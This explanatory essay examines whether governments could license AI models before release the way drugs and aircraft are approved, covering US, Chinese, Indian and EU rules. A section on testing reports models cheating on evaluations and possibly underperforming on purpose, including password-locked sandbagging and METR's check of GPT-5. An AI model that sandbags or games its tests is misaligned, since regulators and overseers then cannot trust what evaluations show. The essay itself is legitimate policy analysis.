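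Their main fear was that a president could use such power to help friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress gave the example of an administration that named the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, which gave it access to a new model before the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested. Officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics before approving its release. These cases are hypothetical, but a secret process would make them hard to detect.

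The administration's history with Anthropic made the fear more plausible. In February the Pentagon told the company to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian", but an appeals court ruled against the company on a motion in April.

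The government also told the public less about its tests as it did more of them. After the June order, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In April the White House had asked the unit's new leader, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. Some officials attributed that to the feud.

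The administration defends its actions as a restrained response to a real danger. Officials said they intervened on GPT-5.6 because its abilities resembled those of Mythos and they wanted to ensure the safeguards were adequate. A White House official described the talks as collaboration with the companies. Lutnick's stated reason for the export controls was foreign military intelligence, a concern unrelated to domestic politics.

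Some evidence supports this defense. The government also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud. It lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, and even the Center for American Progress conceded that another administration might have acted the same way. There are also good reasons for some secrecy, because hackers would learn how to use a jailbreak from a published account of it.

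The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish its deadlines, its grounds for refusing a model, and a way to appeal. It published none of these for the August framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats companies equally. Senator Mark Warner warned in June that officials might use the testing to push companies into changing their products for partisan ends. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model but require public disclosure and court review. Some bills before Congress would put such a process into law.

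### China, India and the European Union

China has the clearest approval requirement of any major government. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This covers most public chatbots in practice. The regulator examines the model and the company waits for its acceptance before launch, so the procedure, officially called a "filing", works as a license for the service. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, after the regulator accepted it. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

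China's technical standard gives companies a score to reach, which American developers lacked in June. For example, a model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer. But many of the tests concern political content, because the measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model that invents medical facts could pass those tests. The measures also exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover the powerful private models that catastrophic-risk advocates worry about. China shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch, but also that an approval office can become a censor, which is close to what American critics feared from a secret framework.

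On March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI model. Google's Gemini chatbot had just angered ministers with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The advisory did not define "under-tested" or explain how to apply for permission. Startup founders protested, and a minister said that it was meant for large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable output instead. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 did not restore the requirement and relied mainly on existing laws.

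The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to undergo a "conformity assessment" before sale, but it usually lets the provider do the assessment itself. The provider tests the system against the Act's requirements, writes up the evidence, signs a declaration that the system complies, and registers it in a public database. Most uses on the Act's high-risk list need no outside approval, though independent bodies do assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside check. The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

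The EU has had separate rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, and report serious incidents. The developer can release it without waiting for a response, but the Commission can later demand changes or have the model withdrawn.

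## Can drug-style approval work for general-purpose AI?

Drug-style approval could probably work as a test for a few well-defined dangers in a general-purpose model that stays on its developer's servers, but it cannot yet show that such a model is safe in general. AI examiners usually lack the stated use, agreed measure of success and unchanging product that drug reviewers have. Supporters and critics of licensing agree about many of the gaps, but disagree about whether regulators could fill them in time and what drawbacks licensing would have in the meantime.

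### What approval needs in order to work

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, addressed this question with Carson Ezell in "An FDA for AI?" (2024). They explain why approval changes how companies behave. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather for itself, so companies run more tests. Drugmakers also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they will soon need the regulator again and have a reason to deal with it honestly.

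General-purpose AI is poorly suited to drug-style approval. Carpenter and Ezell write that approval belongs to "the world of large samples and well-defined risks", in a passage quoted in *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024). The FDA can draw on decades of records to estimate how often a drug will damage the heart, but nobody has such records for AI disasters. Officials may also assume that the worst harm so far is the worst possible, a mistake known as the Lucretius problem. They depend on test results that the applicant could falsify, and they can supervise only a limited number of developers. Leaving oversight to the agencies that regulate finished products would not solve these problems, because those agencies lack enough access to the underlying model.

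Developers may have a stronger incentive to be honest with a regulator in AI than in medicine, because rivals overtake a leading model within a year or so and a developer on bad terms with the regulator would quickly fall behind. The incentive can fail, as it did when Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion. Salvador suggests that Boeing had less to lose because planemakers seek approval for new designs less often. An AI developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead might also think it had little to lose by hiding problems.

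### A scheme modeled on aircraft

Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, thinks approval is worth building toward despite these problems. He bases his plan mainly on how the FAA certifies new aircraft. Developers already build models in stages like an airplane's, from design to an expensive prototype to testing. Few companies can afford to build the largest models, so a regulator could examine each one closely.

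Under Salvador's plan, a company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would first have to predict how capable the model would be at several points during training and show that it could keep thieves out. Officials would compare the predictions with the results as training went on. If the model matched the world's best when training was only a third finished, they could order a pause.

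During the same months, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan a test for each. After training, the company would run the tests and the regulator would repeat some of them, perhaps without revealing which. The resulting certificate would state where and how the company could deploy the model. Inspections, incident reports and further tests would follow.

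Salvador grades twelve practical obstacles to the plan and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval may fail unless much more work is done on them. Nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements, or reliably prove that a model meets them. A company might secretly use an uncertified model internally. A computing threshold goes out of date, and reviews might slow American developers too much. So even this sympathetic plan would require preparation by governments, and they could not have put it into effect in 2024.

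### No single use and no agreed endpoint

Researchers describe general-purpose models as "taskless", and Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator could set a standard for a technology that nobody designed for a particular task. A cancer trial can measure how long patients survive, and crash tests work because they imitate common accidents. For a general-purpose model, officials would have to choose which of its thousands of uses to test.

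Regulators would also have to decide which answers count as harmful. Nearly every member of Congress dislikes disinformation, but Understanding AI expected Republicans and Democrats to disagree sharply about what it is. Keeping a chatbot off the market for spreading it would then look political, whatever the test results.

The FDA's experience with surrogate endpoints is a reason for caution about approving AI systems based on benchmark scores. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for direct benefit to patients, and the agency can accept one for its faster approvals. It did so in 2021 when it approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, against the advice of its expert committee. Three of the advisers resigned (Marks 2022, *Automating FDA Regulation*). A chatbot's score on a medical exam is also a surrogate, and it may be weak evidence that people who use the chatbot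 get better care.

A regulator could make the problem smaller by asking narrower questions. A 2024 framework from Mitt Romney and three other senators would have examined models for only four kinds of attack. Salvador would set different requirements for a model that only employees use and one open to the public. Both approaches use a list of things the model must not do in place of a drug's intended use, and someone has to make sure the list is complete.

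Aviation rules show how exact a list of safety requirements can be. An airliner's emergency lights must last at least ten minutes after a crash landing, and a flight attendant must be able to get into the cockpit if the pilots collapse. For commercial space launches, the FAA requires the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to be no higher than 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. Engineers can calculate that figure from the rocket's path and the people beneath it, but no one has a reliable way to calculate expected casualties for a language model.

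### Updates, users and copies

An approved pill stays the same, but developers often change their models. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be before the developer has to apply for approval again. If every update required a new application, an urgent security fix could wait months. If few did, the certificate might soon describe a model no longer in use. Salvador would let a certified model stay in service while testers repeated a sample of the original tests. That is a reasonable compromise for small changes, though it lets a bad update reach users before the tests catch it.

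A model can also become more dangerous even if nobody changes it. Users may find a better way to prompt it, or connect it to software that lets it make plans and carry them out. Understanding AI made this point about Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. Neither program worked well in 2023, but they showed how a harmless model could become part of a dangerous system. Regular retesting with the newest techniques would help, as long as the regulator could still act on the results.

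Much of the harm from an AI model depends on who uses it. Drugs have this problem too, since some people abuse opioid painkillers that other patients need. But a drug abuser needs a steady supply of pills, which doctors and pharmacies can limit. A person planning a cyberattack may need a model's help only once, and the request may look just like one from an engineer protecting a hospital. Whether a release is safe therefore depends partly on identity checks and monitoring, which an examiner can inspect but cannot evaluate by testing the model alone.

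The comparison fails most completely on recalls. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists after Elixir Sulfanilamide, and they retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. In early 2024 the FAA grounded every Boeing 737-9 MAX until inspectors could check it. Officials could similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not one whose weights are public.

Approval to publish weights would therefore have to be right the first time. Salvador wants testers to try every method that future users will have, which for a model with public weights includes retraining it to remove its safeguards. A model would probably fail if only those safeguards kept it from giving instructions for making a weapon.

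### What 300,000 good answers would prove

Suppose a regulator requires 95 percent confidence that a chatbot makes a harmful error less than once in 100,000 answers. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of *n* answers without such an error would be (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 300,000. The developer would therefore need about 300,000 independent trials with no harmful errors. A single error would raise the required number to about 474,000.

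The chatbot can produce about 300,000 answers quickly, but someone has to judge them. At five minutes each, experts would need 25,000 hours, or about three months for a team of 50. AI graders would be faster, but the regulator would need to know how often they were wrong.

A chatbot that gave a billion answers a day and only just met the standard would still make about 10,000 harmful errors daily, and the test can't determine whether that number is acceptable. To show with the same confidence that the chatbot made fewer than one harmful error a day, the developer would need about three billion error-free trials.

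The trial questions also have to resemble what people ask. If the developer wrote 1,000 questions and reworded each one 300 times, it would have 300,000 answers but far less evidence than 300,000 different questions would provide, because a model that gets a question right will usually get the rewordings right too. A limited release produces a better sample but exposes some people to the errors.

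Random sampling is even less informative about deliberate misuse, because it estimates how often a model fails on ordinary questions, and attackers do not ask ordinary questions. If a jailbreak appeared in only one of every ten million normal conversations, a test of 300,000 conversations would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who found it could use it in every conversation and post it online for others. Red teaming can uncover some jailbreaks, but a failed search shows only that the testers did not find one in the time they had.

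Sampling also assumes that a product behaves the same way during the test as it does afterwards. Volkswagen equipped 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Repeating those tests would not have exposed the devices. An employee told regulators about them in 2015, ignoring instructions from supervisors. According to Salvador, researchers have shown that an AI developer may be able to cheat tests in the same way, by training a model to act less capable than it is unless the user enters a password.

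A model might also deliberately underperform in testing without its developer intending it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for this before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. It used another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review did find many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident in the results, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A regulator would need this sort of evidence, but it depends on the developer answering truthfully and on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing. METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved.

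### Models are outgrowing the tests

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it is too weak to do serious harm. A developer making this argument needs tests that the model fails, and such tests are running out. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In a November 2026 report with "getting harder to measure" in its title, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The earlier tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so METR had to build longer ones.

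Longer tests cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt every task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not counting the work of writing the tasks. Developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford that. Drugmakers spend much more. A study that Guha and colleagues cite put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion.

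Time is the harder problem, because a test that takes several months to build may be out of date when it is ready. Once a developer can no longer show that its model is too weak to be dangerous, it has to show that its safeguards work, and attackers have good reason to look for requests the safeguards miss.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject licensing mainly because they think it would be hard to enforce. In AI as Normal Technology in June 2023, they pointed out that malicious developers could simply not apply for a license. Governments could look for them by monitoring data centers, but training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, had cost less than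 $1 million to train. They thought that policing everyone who could spend that much would take draconian surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation, and that licensing would gain a few years at most.

They also thought licensing would make some risks worse by leaving a few companies in control. If many employers screened applicants with the same licensed model, they could all reject the same person. A security flaw in that model would expose all the products built on it.

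Supporters of licensing can reply that the newest models stay expensive even as older ones get cheap. When Salvador wrote, researchers expected a leading model to cost $1 billion to train by 2027, and a project of that size is hard to hide. A delay of a few years could also be valuable. If a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, the delay gives companies time to fix the flaws it would exploit.

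The reply works less well for a license with a fixed threshold. Salvador cites a forecast that training a model as capable as one at the 10^26 threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. Sam Altman told the Senate that more efficient methods are a reason to lower the threshold. But cheaper chips would push many more developers over it, which is a reason to raise it. Salvador suggests several tiers, with full review only for the largest projects, but dangerous models that are cheap to train would then get lighter checks.

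Narayanan and Kapoor's two complaints are also in tension, because a license that nobody could enforce would not keep many competitors out. Both could still be partly true if law-abiding startups gave up while criminals and foreign developers carried on. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible for a country to regulate domestic AI use, but thinks traditional regulation is weaker against developers competing globally.

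### Would officials know enough to decide?

Guha and colleagues doubt that the government has the people to run a licensing system. Officials would have to write the criteria, judge the applications, watch for violations and revoke licenses. The FDA authorized its first medical AI device in 1995 and still struggles with updates to such devices. A single new agency would find it hard to use existing agencies' expertise without duplicating their work.

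Hiring figures support the worry. About 5 percent of people with AI doctorates work in government, compared with 9 percent of all doctorate holders, according to Salvador. The FAA office that certifies aircraft has more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts.

Salvador answers that an AI regulator would need far fewer people, because it would review only a handful of models at a time. It could bring in academics for particular cases and build a private collection of tests. Developers could pay fees to help fund it. Fees supplied slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024, but relying on them makes it easier for an industry to capture its regulator.

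Putting the burden of proof on the developer also helps, because officials don't have to find every fault themselves. But they must be able to recognize a bad argument, or their agency will end up approving or refusing nearly everything.

Guha and colleagues also question whether expert examiners would be examining the right thing. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs a laboratory and materials as well as instructions, and controlling laboratories and materials might prevent more attacks than licensing chatbots would. They compare the fear of AI to the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, when people worried that amateurs would create diseases at home, but the feared attacks did not happen. One false alarm is weak evidence about a different technology, but the point about laboratories holds even if the danger from AI is real. A government could also both license models and control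 materials.

### The costs of a wrong approval and of delay

A drug regulator can harm patients by approving a bad drug or by delaying a good one. Newspapers can name the patients a bad drug harmed, but few patients ever learn that a delayed drug would have helped them. Officials therefore tend to hear more about bad approvals than about delays, unless patients organize. In the 1980s, patient groups and drug companies pressed the FDA to move faster, and it created quicker routes to approval.

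FDA reviews got faster. The median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Guha and colleagues cite researchers who found that the FDA may have saved time partly by relying on less evidence. Salvador cites a similar fall, from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but takes it as a sign that regulators and companies get better with practice. Both explanations could be right. Marks reports that critics of the faster approval routes fear these routes expose patients to riskier drugs and leave the public paying for treatments that don't work.

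These figures measure how long companies waited, not how many lives a faster or slower review would have saved, so an AI regulator can't use them to decide how long a review should take. That also depends heavily on the harm in question.

Suppose a three-month review of an AI model would cost the public $6 billion in lost benefits and would catch half of all dangerous models. If a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage, the review is worth its cost only when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 12 percent (6 ÷ (0.5 × 100)). If the damage would be $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.12 percent. People who agree about how slow and unreliable a review is can therefore disagree about whether to require it, because they have different harms in mind, such as bad medical advice or a pandemic.

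Delay would probably be a bigger drawback in AI than in medicine. At the pace METR reported, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles about three times in 11 months. If a model waited that long for approval, as a new drug does, the newest models could handle tasks about eight times as long by the time it came out. A release license would delay customers' access but not the developer's own use of its better models, so the gap between the company's models and the public's would grow.

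### What would have to come first

Salvador most urgently recommends better tests, written criteria for releasing a model, and ways to track who is using large amounts of computing power. He also wants research, before any approvals begin, on how to keep delays short and choose which models to review. Regulators would have to protect companies' secrets, and might make departing officials wait before joining a developer. Employees who reported violations would be protected and rewarded, since inspectors might never notice a model that a company was secretly using internally.

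He suggests that a government could start with a weak form of approval, in which officials accept a company's own records without checking most of them. Companies might still test more to get approved quickly. The danger is that the public would take approval as proof that a model was safe.

In their policy brief, Guha and colleagues recommend that regulators learn from supervised test environments before any licensing system begins. They also recommend reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, which would teach officials about the risks without a huge increase in staff. Several years of incident reports would begin to supply the records that Carpenter and Ezell found missing, at least for common errors, but would help much less with a catastrophe that has never happened.
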